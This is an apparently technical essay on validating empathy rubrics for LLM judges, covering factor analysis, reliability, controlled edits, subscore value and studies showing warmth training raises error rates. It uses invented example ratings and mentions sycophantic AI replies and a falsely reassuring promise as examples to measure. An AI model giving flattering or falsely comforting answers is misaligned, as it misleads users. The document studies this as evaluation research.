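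A correlation between two measures can mislead in either direction if the evaluator ignores what they measure. Rönkkö and Cho give the example of two thermometers, one of which works only above freezing and the other only below. Their readings correlate at only about .45, although both measure temperature. In contrast, a study that included only blonde men and dark-haired women could not separate the effects of hair colour and gender, although they are different things. Similarly, an ordinary sample of replies may not separate understanding from kindness if every reply that shows understanding of the user is also kind.

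### One factor, three factors, or a general factor

Factor analysis can use all the criteria at once, but it needs more than one rating for each dimension. Three ratings give only three correlations, and a one-factor model has three loadings that can be adjusted to fit them. Loadings of .95, .86 and .58 fit the judge's original correlations perfectly. For example, .95 × .86 gives the .82 between understanding and concern. Because the model has as many loadings as there are correlations, this perfect fit is not evidence that there is only one quality.

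The nine criteria provide a real test. Their average correlations, also invented, are:

| | Understanding | Concern | Invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding criteria | .70 | | |
| Concern criteria | .56 | .64 | |
| Invitation criteria | .40 | .36 | .64 |

A one-factor model assumes that a single quality accounts for all of these correlations. Under that model, the correlations between dimensions imply that each invitation criterion has a loading of .51 on that factor, so two invitation criteria should correlate at .51 × .51 = .26. They actually correlate at .64, so they share something that the other criteria don't.

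A model with three correlated factors fits these invented numbers exactly. The factors for understanding and concern correlate at .84, the same as their HTMT, and each correlates with invitation at about .6. Merging understanding and concern into one factor would make the fit clearly worse. For their six criteria, the chi-square statistic, which measures misfit, would rise by about 44, far more than the 3.84 needed to reject the merged model.

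That result shows only that the correlation between the factors isn't exactly 1. To measure how much separate information there is, the evaluator can use a model with a general factor that affects all nine criteria and a specific factor for each dimension. Each understanding criterion has a general loading of √(.56 × .40 / .36) = .79, and similar calculations give .71 for concern and .51 for invitation. Squaring the loading gives the share of a criterion's variation that comes from the general factor.

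| Criteria | General loading | Variation from the general factor | Variation specific to the dimension | Variation unique to one criterion, including error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | .79 | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Concern | .71 | 50% | 14% | 36% |
| Invitation | .51 | 26% | 38% | 36% |

Omega hierarchical is the share of the variation in the total score that comes from the general factor. The Personality Project, a website on statistics for psychologists, describes how to calculate it from an ordinary factor analysis. When every item has a standard deviation of 1, the formula is

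omega hierarchical = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total

The nine general loadings add up to 6.02. The variance of the total is 9 plus twice the sum of the 36 correlations between the criteria, which comes to 44.64. Omega hierarchical is therefore 6.02² / 44.64 = .81, so most of the variation in the total reflects one quality. Cronbach's alpha for the same nine criteria is higher, at .90, because it also counts variation that only the criteria of one dimension share. In a worked example from the Personality Project with nine ability tests, such as vocabulary and letter series, alpha is .89 and omega hierarchical is .74.

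The same method shows how much of each sub-score is specific to its dimension, which the chi-square test alone does not show. When the three criteria for each dimension are added up, only 10% of the variation in the understanding score is specific to understanding, compared with 18% for concern and 50% for invitation.

Measures of fit can't distinguish between the last two models here, because with three dimensions a general factor can reproduce any correlations between the three factors, as long as the loadings have possible values. *Evaluating bifactor models* observes that researchers usually prefer models with general and specific factors because they fit better, and often don't examine omega and similar statistics. *Recommendations for Adjudicating Among Alternative Structural Models of Psychopathology* (2023) also criticises reliance on fit, and suggests looking at the size, consistency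 and precision of the loadings.

Reise, Scheines and colleagues examined omega hierarchical as a way to decide whether data are "unidimensional enough" to treat as a single quality. This is more useful than asking whether exactly one factor exists. But a high value could come from either real overlap between the dimensions or a halo effect, so the evaluator should repeat the analysis with the panel's ratings and compare the loadings.

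### Why high reliability can say little about the judge

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, September 2026) explains why an alpha of .90 and a repeat-run reliability of .90 may not be good news about the judge. Alpha and the correction for noise both come from classical test theory, which treats each score as a true value plus error.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions and so knew which of the ten claims on each answer's checklist it contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each claim as present or absent. For the 180 answers with usable results, it marked 4.72% of the claims incorrectly. KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no items, was .5223 for the judge's marks and .5231 for the correct marks, so a judge that made no errors would have seemed about as unreliable.

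KR-20 was low mainly because the answers varied little in underlying quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from .01, when all the answers had the same underlying quality, to .68, when their quality varied widely. Raising the error rate from 0 to 5% in the most varied set lowered KR-20 by only .04.

Some errors can increase KR-20. If Zhu's judge had made the same proportion of errors independently, KR-20 would have averaged .47. The actual value was higher because the errors tended to occur together in the same answers. Halo has the same effect, because a judge with a good overall impression of a reply may wrongly give it credit on several criteria at once.

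Zhu tested two other statistics that readers might mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. For the correct marks, whose accuracy was 1 by definition, one statistic ranged from .54 to .68 and the other from .75 to .85.

The study used one judge, and the usable answers came from only 13 questions, so a difference in KR-20 of up to about .07 in either direction remains possible. The checklist claims also appeared word for word in the answers, so checking for them was much easier than judging understanding. But the main argument doesn't depend on these details. Ratings from one judge with one set of instructions don't show how another judge or different wording would have changed them.

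Repeated runs can't show whether a judge's scores are right. In an earlier pilot, Zhu's judge gave each of 20 answers the same scores in both runs, so its repeat-run reliability was 1 whether or not the scores were right. Zhu recommends also varying the wording of the instructions, but three wordings are too few for a precise estimate of reliability. In simulated studies with three wordings and a true reliability of about .85, most estimates fell between .67 and .99.

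The range of quality in the replies also affects the correction for noise. Suppose the judge's reliability of .90 came from the 96 constructed replies, which include very good and very bad examples. True differences then account for 90% of the variance in those ratings, and error for 10%. If the ordinary replies have half as much true variance and the same amount of error, the reliability on them is .45 / (.45 + .10) = .82. Dividing the observed correlation between understanding and concern, .82, by this reliability gives a corrected correlation of 1.00 instead of .91. Reliability and correlation should therefore be measured on the same replies.

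Zhu suggests reporting the spread of the answers alongside any reliability figure, calculating the same figure from correct marks where they exist, and giving the judge's error rates for each criterion. Zhu's judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of missing claims and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those present. These error rates are far more useful than a KR-20 of .52. For a character rubric, the constructed replies can supply approximate correct marks once human raters confirm that the replies have the intended qualities.

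### Correlations across models and within one model

The 200 replies come from several models, so the correlations so far mix differences in average quality between models with variation among each model's replies. Understanding and concern can be closely related across models but almost unrelated within each one.

Training is one likely reason. A developer who puts a lot of work into emotional conversations will probably improve both qualities, and its model will then score higher on both than a model that received less of this work. Within a single model, other factors matter more. If its replies are all about the same length, those that use more sentences for sympathy have fewer left for what the user wrote, which could make the correlation within the model low or even negative.

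The overall correlation combines the two levels. If *b* is the share of each score's variation that lies between models, and the share is the same for both scores, then

overall *r* = *b* × (*r* across models) + (1 − *b*) × (*r* within models)

Suppose *b* is 20%, the correlation across models is .95, and the correlation within them is .10. The overall correlation is then .20 × .95 + .80 × .10 = .27. Which correlation matters depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model can use either score, because the two are correlated at .95 across models. A developer trying to find out why particular replies fail needs both scores, because they are almost unrelated within a model.

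Messages can also make ratings on different dimensions rise and fall together. For example, a user who says plainly how she feels makes it easier to show both understanding and concern. If every reply answers a different message, the evaluator can't separate this effect from the quality of the replies. If five models each answer the same 40 messages, the evaluator has 200 replies and can subtract each model's average and each message's average before calculating the correlations. Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same message, so a training score depends on how the dimensions correlate among those attempts.

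Strauss and Preacher note that researchers often fit ordinary factor models to data that are probably clustered, ignoring the groups. They add that models with a general factor often fit well, and that researchers may give them too much credit as explanations of how the data arose. In ratings of AI replies, a general factor could simply reflect the difference between good and bad AI models.

### How many replies and models

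More replies make correlations within models more precise, but they do little for correlations across models. With five models, each dimension has only five averages, no matter how many replies are averaged. Two unrelated dimensions would correlate above .80 or below −.80 by chance about one time in ten. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .50 still has a 95% interval of about .13 to .75.

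Factor analysis is more fragile because it depends on many such correlations at once. With average scores for *m* models, it can find at most *m* − 1 factors, so rating five models on nine criteria can't reveal more than four, whatever the criteria measure. One unusual model, or several from the same developer, can also create a factor.

Contreras tested only 25 models with a 240-item questionnaire. Besides the five main factors, a standard method for choosing the number of factors picked out 19 small ones, which Contreras dismissed as artefacts. The strict confirmatory model had a comparative fit index of .528, far below the usual standard of .95. Contreras therefore relied on whether the five factors reappeared when the data changed. Most did, but when OpenAI's four models were removed, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to .611, where .95 or more counts as equivalent.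 Contreras calculated that confirming a true correlation of .40 across models would take about 50 models.

The simulations by Rönkkö and Cho give a rough guide for correlations between replies. The typical error in the table comes from simulations with three good items per dimension. The last two columns average over designs with better and worse items, and show how often the upper end of the 95% interval reached .85 even though the true correlation was lower.

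| Sample size | Typical error when the true correlation is .80 | Reached .85 when the truth was .70 | Reached .85 when the truth was .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .09 | 69% | 95% |
| 100 | .06 | 40% | 89% |
| 250 | .04 | 15% | 70% |
| 1,000 | .02 | 3% | 25% |

About 250 replies are usually enough to show that two dimensions with a true correlation of .70 fall below the limit. If the true correlation is .80, even 1,000 replies will fail to show this a quarter of the time. These figures assume independent observations, so 1,000 replies to the same 20 messages would provide less information than 1,000 independent replies.

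### When the parts are ingredients

Several of these tests assume that a common quality causes the scores, so they don't apply to formative parts, which together make up a whole. The criteria within a dimension may be formative, and so may the dimensions within the virtue.

Suppose the evaluator defines concern as expressing sympathy, offering practical help and respecting the user's privacy. A reply can do any one of these without the others, so the three criteria may correlate at only .20. Alpha and omega are then unsuitable measures of quality, and the HTMT can mislead too. If the understanding criteria also correlate at only .20 with one another, and criteria from different dimensions correlate at .18, the HTMT is .18 / .20 = .90. That value suggests that the dimensions are nearly identical, even though the criteria are only weakly related. The software company SmartPLS accordingly describes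 discriminant validity assessment, including the HTMT, as a check on reflectively measured constructs, meaning those that cause their indicators.

Factor analysis can still summarise which ingredients often occur together, but it can't show which ones belong on the list. The correction for noise still works if the reliabilities come from repeated ratings by suitable raters rather than from alpha. The comparison between the judge and the panel also still works, because it tests only whether their ratings of the same part agree more than their ratings of different parts.

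If understanding, concern and invitation are each part of a good reply, omega hierarchical is a poor way to decide which to keep. Dropping invitation would raise it, because the remaining six criteria have more in common, but the total would no longer reflect whether the model had asked the woman anything about her father.

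## Changing one quality at a time to see which scores move

A reply that shows more understanding than another may also be kinder, longer and better written. A high correlation between understanding and concern scores therefore has several possible causes, even if the evaluator collects more replies.

An experiment can rule out most of those causes. The evaluator takes one reply, removes or weakens a single quality, keeps the rest the same, and has the judge score both versions. Suppose the score for concern falls when the evaluator removed only the understanding. A better model or an easier message can't explain the drop, because both versions answer the same message in nearly the same words.

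### Making and checking the edits

The best starting points are replies that score well on every dimension, because a score that is already low can't fall much. The earlier reply that covered all three dimensions would work. The table shows one possible edit for each dimension.

| Quality to remove | Original words | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "You'd promised him, and it sounds as though the guilt came back when you found his glasses." | "You wrote that he moved on Tuesday and that you came across his glasses in the kitchen tonight." |
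| Concern | "I'm so sorry, this is a hard night." | "The move was only a few days ago." |
| Invitation | "What went through your mind when you saw them?" | "Glasses are easy to leave behind in a move." |

The replacements keep the length about the same, which matters because judges may reward length. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) removed a pattern from the internal activity of a small model, Gemma 2. The pattern was linked to replies that communicate an understanding of the other person's experience. The scores GPT-4o gave the replies for understanding fell by 0.40 on a seven-point scale, but the replies had also shrunk from about 100 words to 66. After Jisun adjusted for length and for differences between prompts, the fall was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

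Raters then need to confirm that each edit lowered the intended quality and no other. They see the original and edited versions in random order, without labels, and say for each dimension whether one version shows more of it. The evaluator keeps a pair only if most raters see a loss in the intended quality and no loss in the others.

A language model is a poor substitute at this step. In the study of scientific overclaiming by Chen and colleagues, an early version of the procedure kept an edit only if a model judged that it strengthened the claim. The model rejected all 12 edits of one type, which made claims sound more certain. Its responses noted the change but dismissed it as unimportant. Keeping only the edits that a model accepts would make every judge look more sensitive than it is.

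Control edits change only style, such as the order of two clauses, and leave everything the rubric covers the same. What counts as style depends on the dimension. Chen and colleagues point out that a more formal register is irrelevant to whether a claim is well calibrated but relevant to its tone. Making the reply to the woman more formal would therefore be a fair control for understanding, but not for concern.

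Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, but phrases such as "as is well known" added new claims. They used neither type of lengthening because their three annotators agreed too little about it. In all, they kept 246 of 288 relevant edits and 96 of 190 control edits, so an evaluator should write more edits than the test needs.

Finally, the judge scores the originals, edits and controls in separate calls, in random order and without labels. Scoring the same texts a second time shows how much the scores vary without any edits.

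### Reading the leaks

The table below gives invented average score changes for 60 replies. The scale runs from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for partial losses than the draft rubric's 0 to 2.

| Edit | Understanding | Concern | Invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of her feeling removed | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Expression of concern removed | −0.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Question removed | −0.3 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
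| Style only | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Each score changes most when its own quality is changed, and the invitation score barely changes otherwise. But removing the paraphrase lowers the concern score by 0.9 points, which is 60% as much as it lowers the understanding score. Reducing concern lowers the understanding score by only 0.3 points, which is 17% of the 1.8-point drop in the concern score. A correlation between the two scores could not show this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

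If the score changes have a standard deviation of 1 point across replies, 60 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.25 points. The change of 0.9 is then clearly too large to be chance. The two changes of 0.3 are barely distinguishable from zero and can't be distinguished from the 0.1 that a change of style produces.

Some of the 0.9 leak may come from the replies rather than the judge. Seeing one's feelings put accurately into words can be comforting, so the paraphrase may also have conveyed some concern. The human check should have caught the obvious cases, but people may call two versions equal when one is slightly less caring. To measure this, the evaluator can have people score concern too, with each person seeing only one version of a reply. If their scores also fall by 0.9, the replies themselves probably differ in concern, but if they fall by only 0.2, most of the leak comes from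 the judge.

The evaluator can also make the paraphrase wrong instead of removing it: "it sounds as though you felt relieved when you found his glasses." The sentence is as attentive as before, but inaccurate. If the concern score doesn't drop this time, the judge had been counting the act of paraphrasing as a sign of care, and a line in the rubric might correct that. If the score drops again, the judge is marking down a caring reply for being mistaken, even though the anchor allows credit for concern "even if it misreads her". A second drop would be much better evidence of halo than a high correlation.

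The smaller leak may have occurred because "This is a hard night" expresses sympathy but also refers to how she feels. Replacing only "I'm so sorry" would test that.

### Steady judges that miss the change

Chen and colleagues used models from three families to write the edits, check them and judge the results. People decided whether each edit made the claim go further than its evidence. The seven judges graded every sentence on a scale, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its verdict unchanged on at least 90% of control edits. Without these cut-offs, a judge whose verdicts changed at random would have looked sensitive.

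The averages, 94.5% steady on control edits and 31.9% responsive to relevant ones, conceal large differences between types of edit:

| Edit to the scientific claim | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Unsupported intensifier added | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Yes | 21.0% |
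| Clauses reordered | No | 8.4% |
| More formal register | No | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | No | 2.9% |

The empathy edits mostly remove something, so it would be a problem if judges noticed additions more easily than removals. These results show no clear sign of that, since judges missed added intensifiers about as often as removed hedges, and missed removed conditions less often.

The judges also differed a good deal, with Claude Haiku 4.5 responding to 56.1% of the relevant edits and Llama 4 Scout to 9.3%. Most of the seven judges were the cheaper models in their families, so stronger ones may do better. Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for the study's four domains. The results also don't show how often a judge would fail to notice that a paraphrase had been removed from an empathetic reply.

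Each judge gave only one kind of verdict, so the study can't show whether a judge's score for one quality affects its score for another. The fullest evidence on that comes from an older paper, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, by Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024). They applied 18 types of edit to summaries and other short texts, and had GPT-3.5 score the texts on 11 criteria. Forty annotators checked a sample to establish which criteria each edit should affect.

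Making a text contradict its source lowered its non-contradiction score by 3.68 points, but it also lowered its grammar score by 2.78, although the grammar was fine. Spelling mistakes lowered grammar by 3.65 and non-contradiction by 1.22. The unintended drop was therefore 76% as large as the intended one in the first case and 33% in the second. Deleting a whole sentence lowered informativeness by only 0.11. GPT-4's scores responded more to the intended changes, but also more to irrelevant ones. Telling the judge to use only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

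An evaluator can also keep the reply the same and change the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations, so the judge should have reversed every verdict. It reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts on replies from Gemma and 32.2% on those from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but the result suggests that the judge often relied on something other than the criterion it was given.

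*EMPA* tested empathy scoring by making 98 replies sycophantic. A judge with no rubric raised its scores by 1.65 points on average. A judge with a rubric at least moved its scores in the right direction, lowering them by 0.36 and marking down 86% of the altered replies.

### Parts that add up to the whole

In *What makes the whole?* (2026), Bhat and Varma tested whether being able to predict a judge's overall scores from its sub-scores shows that the judge assessed each part and then combined them. They used four models and three prompts on four datasets covering summaries, dialogues and essays. Weighted combinations of the sub-scores predicted the overall scores well, with *R*² between .755 and .934.

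The models' weights, however, bore little resemblance to people's. Bhat and Varma ranked the attributes by how much each mattered to the overall score, then compared the models' rankings with the human ones. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −.07 to .20. When the researchers degraded one attribute at a time, a judge whose overall score could be reconstructed from its attribute scores was not necessarily sensitive to the change.

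Halo would produce the same combination of results. Suppose a judge's overall score is simply its general impression of a text, and that impression also accounts for 60% of the variation in each of five attribute scores. If the rest is unrelated noise, the attributes together will predict the overall score with

*R*² = (5 × .60) / (1 + 4 × .60) = .88

The judge may not have weighed any of the five attributes. The weights are also hard to estimate when attributes are this closely related, so some of the disagreement with human rankings could be noise.

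How the rubric divided quality into parts explained 38% of the variation in how judges combined those parts, while the choice of model explained 2%. With only four datasets, the rubric's effect is hard to separate from that of the texts, but an evaluator who finds that changing one quality moves another's score should probably try rewriting the rubric before replacing the judge.

### When the same words carry both qualities

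The main objection to the method is that some qualities can't change alone. The line "You've been carrying that promise for years" shows understanding, and many readers also find it the kindest line in the reply. Any edit that removes the understanding removes the kindness too. Anyone who doubts that thick concepts such as kindness can be separated into description and evaluation will expect this to happen often.

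If writers can't lower one quality in a reply without also lowering another, the two may not be separate dimensions. One writer's failure is weak evidence, but several writers could each try to edit replies to the same 60 messages. Suppose readers confirm 50 edits that lower concern alone and only 10 that lower understanding alone. Understanding is then probably part of what those readers mean by concern, and the evaluator should narrow the definition of concern or merge the two dimensions. The 10 successful edits would also come from replies in which the two qualities are unusually easy to separate, so a small change in their concern scores would be weak evidence about the other 50 replies.

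Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair had the same opening and closing lines, but in the middle one named the person's particular experience and the other gave a general acknowledgement. A classifier trained on EPITOME ratings scored the more specific reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, which could easily be chance.

People did no better than the classifier in a separate test. Six volunteers compared eight pairs of replies meant to differ in understanding and eight meant to differ in warmth. They picked the reply with more understanding in 21 of 47 choices and the warmer one in 23 of 42. If readers can't see the intended difference, a classifier's failure to detect it is little evidence that the classifier is faulty.

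It is also hard to change one quality at a time in language models. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) pushed the internal activity of three small models towards one part of EPITOME, and automatic classifiers scored the replies from 0 to 2. Pushing Llama 3.1 towards exploring raised that score by 0.57 but lowered the score for emotional reactions, EPITOME's term for warmth and concern, by 0.23. The researchers suggest that questions replaced sympathetic sentences. Part of the effect came from the examples they used to find the direction to push in. In a separate comparison, balancing those examples on the other qualities reduced the loss from 0.12 to 0.05.

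Instructions also changed more than they were meant to. When Ha and colleagues told Qwen2.5 to reflect the person's situation, show understanding and ask one open question, its replies shrank by almost half and its score for emotional reactions fell from 1.37 to 0.90. Evaluators should therefore edit a phrase by hand rather than ask a model for a new reply with less of one quality.

Changing the user's message avoids the objection because the reply stays the same. For example, the warm reply told the woman, "It must be such a relief to know he's safe." If her message had said that she slept through the night for the first time in months, that line would be a reasonable reading of her feelings. The score for understanding should then rise, and the score for concern should not change.

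*EMPA* describes a similar test, in which researchers reversed details of the user's persona in 251 cases and kept the text fixed. A judge with no rubric gave the same score in 52% of cases, and a judge with a rubric did so in 44%. The project's full scoring method, which also combines the rubric scores into a measure of progress, gave a lower score in 72.5%. Some replies suit both versions of a person, so an unchanged score isn't always a mistake, and people need to check these pairs too.

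## Deciding which scores to report and reward

After testing the dimensions, an evaluator can keep them separate, merge some of them, report one overall score, or give written comments without numbers.

| What to report | Evidence that favours it |
|---|---|
| Separate scores | Raters agree on each dimension, and each score adds something to the total |
| Two dimensions merged | The combined score is reliable, but the ratings can't tell the two apart |
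| One overall score | One quality accounts for nearly all the differences, or readers only need to rank models |
| Written comments | Raters can point to faults but can't agree on a number, or there are too few replies |

In the invented ratings from the reading-glasses example, understanding and concern are a borderline case. The LLM judge barely distinguishes them, but people can write replies that are high on one and low on the other. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing and repairing rubrics, merges two criteria only if no such reply is possible. By that rule, the accurate replies and the warm replies are enough to keep the dimensions separate.

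One solution is to report the human panel's three scores separately but average the judge's scores for understanding and concern. The judge's average agrees with the panel's at .64, compared with .58 for understanding alone and .55 for concern alone. The average needs a broader label, such as "supportive response", so that nobody reads it as a measure of understanding alone.

Written comments suit qualities such as dismissing emotions, on which LLM judges agreed poorly with experts. A list of possibly dismissive lines for a person to check is more useful than an unreliable score. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) combines scores and comments. Its LLM judge reads a ten-turn conversation and gives one score from 1 to 4 for sycophancy and another for how well the model acknowledges the user's feelings. The judge then lists which of ten rules the model broke but can't change the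 scores, so a long list doesn't make a failure look more severe.

### Does a sub-score beat the total?

Test developers in education face the same decision when they consider giving candidates a breakdown by subject. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed reporting a sub-score only if it predicts the true sub-score more accurately than the total does. The true sub-score is the average that the same person or reply would get over many repetitions. The total can help predict it because someone who does well overall has probably done well in each part.

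*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes an imaginary candidate on a real test for primary school teachers. She scored 12 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but her total was close to average. Her true mathematics score is estimated at 13.1 from her mathematics score and at 18.3 from her total. On this test, the estimate from the mathematics score is more accurate. For reading, social studies and science, the estimate from the total is more accurate, so only the mathematics sub-score meets the criterion for reporting.

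Haberman's test compares how much of the variation in true sub-scores each estimate predicts. For the sub-score, this share equals its reliability. For the total, it is

(covariance of true sub-score and total)² / (variance of true sub-score × variance of total)

Suppose every dimension has a standard deviation of 1 and the total is their sum. The panel's understanding score has a reliability of .80, so the true score has a variance of .80. Understanding correlates at .60 with concern and .35 with invitation, and concern and invitation correlate at .30. Then:

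- covariance with the total = .80 + .60 + .35 = 1.75
- variance of the total = 3 + 2 × (.60 + .35 + .30) = 5.50
- share predicted by the total = 1.75² / (.80 × 5.50) = .70

Since .80 is higher than .70, the panel's understanding score passes. For the judge, the reliability is .90 and the correlations are .82, .55 and .50:

- covariance with the total = .90 + .82 + .55 = 2.27
- variance of the total = 3 + 2 × (.82 + .55 + .50) = 6.74
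- share predicted by the total = 2.27² / (.90 × 6.74) = .85

The judge's score also passes, by .90 to .85. The same calculation for the other dimensions gives:

| | Panel: sub-score | Panel: total | Judge: sub-score | Judge: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | .80 | .70 | .90 | .85 |
| Concern | .75 | .66 | .90 | .81 |
| Invitation | .85 | .48 | .90 | .63 |

The judge passes partly because its .90 is reliability across repeated runs, which counts consistent habits, such as giving extra credit for kind wording, as signal. The result shows only that the judge's understanding score is a good guide to the average score it would give over many runs.

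The judge's understanding score would fail if its reliability were below about .86, and agreement between different judges could easily be lower than that. At .75, the corrected correlation between understanding and concern would exceed 1. Sinharay and colleagues conclude in such cases that the sub-scores have no added value.

A stricter check is whether the judge's sub-score predicts the panel's rating of the same dimension better than the judge's total does. The judge's scores for understanding, concern and invitation correlate at .58, .53 and .35 with the panel's understanding score. The judge's total therefore correlates with it at

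(.58 + .53 + .35) / √6.74 = .56

The judge's understanding score predicts the panel's understanding score (.58) only slightly better than the judge's total does. The same is true for concern, where the judge's concern score predicts the panel's at .55 and the total predicts it at .54. For invitation, the figures are .75 and .55. By this check, invitation is the only one of the judge's scores that is clearly worth reporting separately.

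Small margins also need a significance test. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to use standard tests for this.

For planning, Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, offer a shortcut based on simulated tests:

value added = 1.15 + .51 × reliability − .67 × corrected correlation with the rest of the test

A result above 1 predicts that the sub-score will pass. This requires a corrected correlation below about .83 if the sub-score's reliability is .80, or below about .76 if its reliability is .70. An evaluator can use a small pilot to see whether a dimension is anywhere near passing before paying for a full set of ratings.

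### How often sub-scores pass in education

Most sub-scores on educational tests don't add value. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 tests in use, of which 16 had no sub-score with added value. In the other nine, only some sub-scores added value, even though the sub-scores averaged at least 24 questions. Simulations suggested that to add value, a sub-score needs about 20 questions and a corrected correlation with the other sub-scores below about .85.

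Test developers often add sub-scores to a test designed to measure a single skill because clients ask for more detail. An evaluator who collects overall empathy ratings and later asks the judge for five sub-scores is doing something similar.

Sinharay and colleagues also show what happens when people act on weak sub-scores. They took the mathematics and science questions from the teachers' test and made three short versions, each with ten questions per subject. On one version, 373 candidates did well in science and poorly in mathematics. On each of the other two, only about half of them scored higher in science than in mathematics. This is partly because the mathematics questions were slightly easier on average. Still, if the first version had been used to assign extra mathematics lessons, many of these candidates would have received them for no good reason.

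Evaluators of AI models can improve reliability more easily than schools can, because they can add raters instead of questions. But more ratings won't make two dimensions more distinct, and averaging over many replies doesn't guarantee a useful sub-score. If two dimensions correlate at .95 across models, the model averages on each dimension need a reliability above about .97 to be more useful than the total of the two.

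Another option is to estimate each dimension from a mixture of its sub-score and the total. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, found that these augmented scores add value more often than ordinary sub-scores. They are more accurate on average, but the warm reply's kindness would raise its total and therefore its score for understanding. This would make it harder for a developer to find replies that are kind but mistaken.

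An honesty score may be the only score that reveals a rare but harmful reply, so failing Haberman's test on ordinary replies isn't a reason to drop it.

### Weights and minimum levels

In a weighted average, the weights determine how much one dimension can make up for another. Suppose the reply promising that everyone settles into a care home "within a fortnight" gets 5 for friendliness and 1 for honesty, while the flatter, honest reply gets 2 and 5. With equal weights, the honest reply scores higher, 3.5 to 3. The reply with the false promise scores higher if friendliness has more than about 57% of the weight.

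A dimension's stated weight may also differ from its actual influence on the average, which depends on how much its scores vary. If honesty scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, friendliness scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, friendliness accounts for 96% of the variance in an equally weighted average. The evaluator should check the spread of each score before claiming that the dimensions count equally.

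For dimensions that correlate highly, the choice of weights hardly matters. With the judge's correlation of .82, a score that is 70% understanding and 30% concern correlates at .97 with one that is 30% understanding and 70% concern. Weights matter most when the dimensions pull in different directions, as Pulipaka and colleagues found when they tested eight models. They compared an ordinary system prompt with one that told the model to put accuracy first:

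| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy failures | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| Failures to acknowledge feelings properly | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Average of the two | 35.0% | 24.6% |

The accuracy prompt had the better average, but it replaced one fault with another. Failures to acknowledge feelings rose in all eight models, and the increase was statistically significant in five. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and acknowledgment of feelings reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9%, with almost no failures on the other measure. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that prompt to do well on their own rubric, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the result shows that the two goals are at least partly compatible.

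If replies must score at least 3 for honesty, the one with the promise about the fortnight fails however friendly it is, just as a reply that exploits the user fails whatever its other scores. But near the minimum, a small rating error can change whether a reply passes. If a reply deserves 3.5 and the rating error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the reply will fail about 16% of the time. Minimum levels therefore work best on dimensions that raters judge reliably, with people checking the borderline cases.

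### What happened when models became warmer

A minimum matters more when a score is the reward in training, because the model will change in whatever way raises that score. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained for warmth alone became less accurate, though their study didn't use a warmth reward.

They began with 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. Error rates rose on all four tests:

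| Test | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation (MASK) | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, larger than any of these averages. When users also stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users expressed emotion as well, the gap was 12.1 points.

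Several checks make simpler explanations less likely. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of the damage. Asking models in a system prompt to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

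The most important check was retraining models to be cold, which suggested that warmth, rather than retraining in general, made them less reliable. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), ran this check on Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, and the version published in *Nature* in April 2026 added GPT-4o.

In October 2026, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* challenged that conclusion with a control the earlier study lacked. The researchers retrained three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on the same kind of conversations, but kept the original replies. Across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, accuracy fell by an average of about 6 points whether the replies were original or warm. The researchers attribute the drop to the mismatch between the multi-turn chats used in training and the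 single factual questions used in testing.

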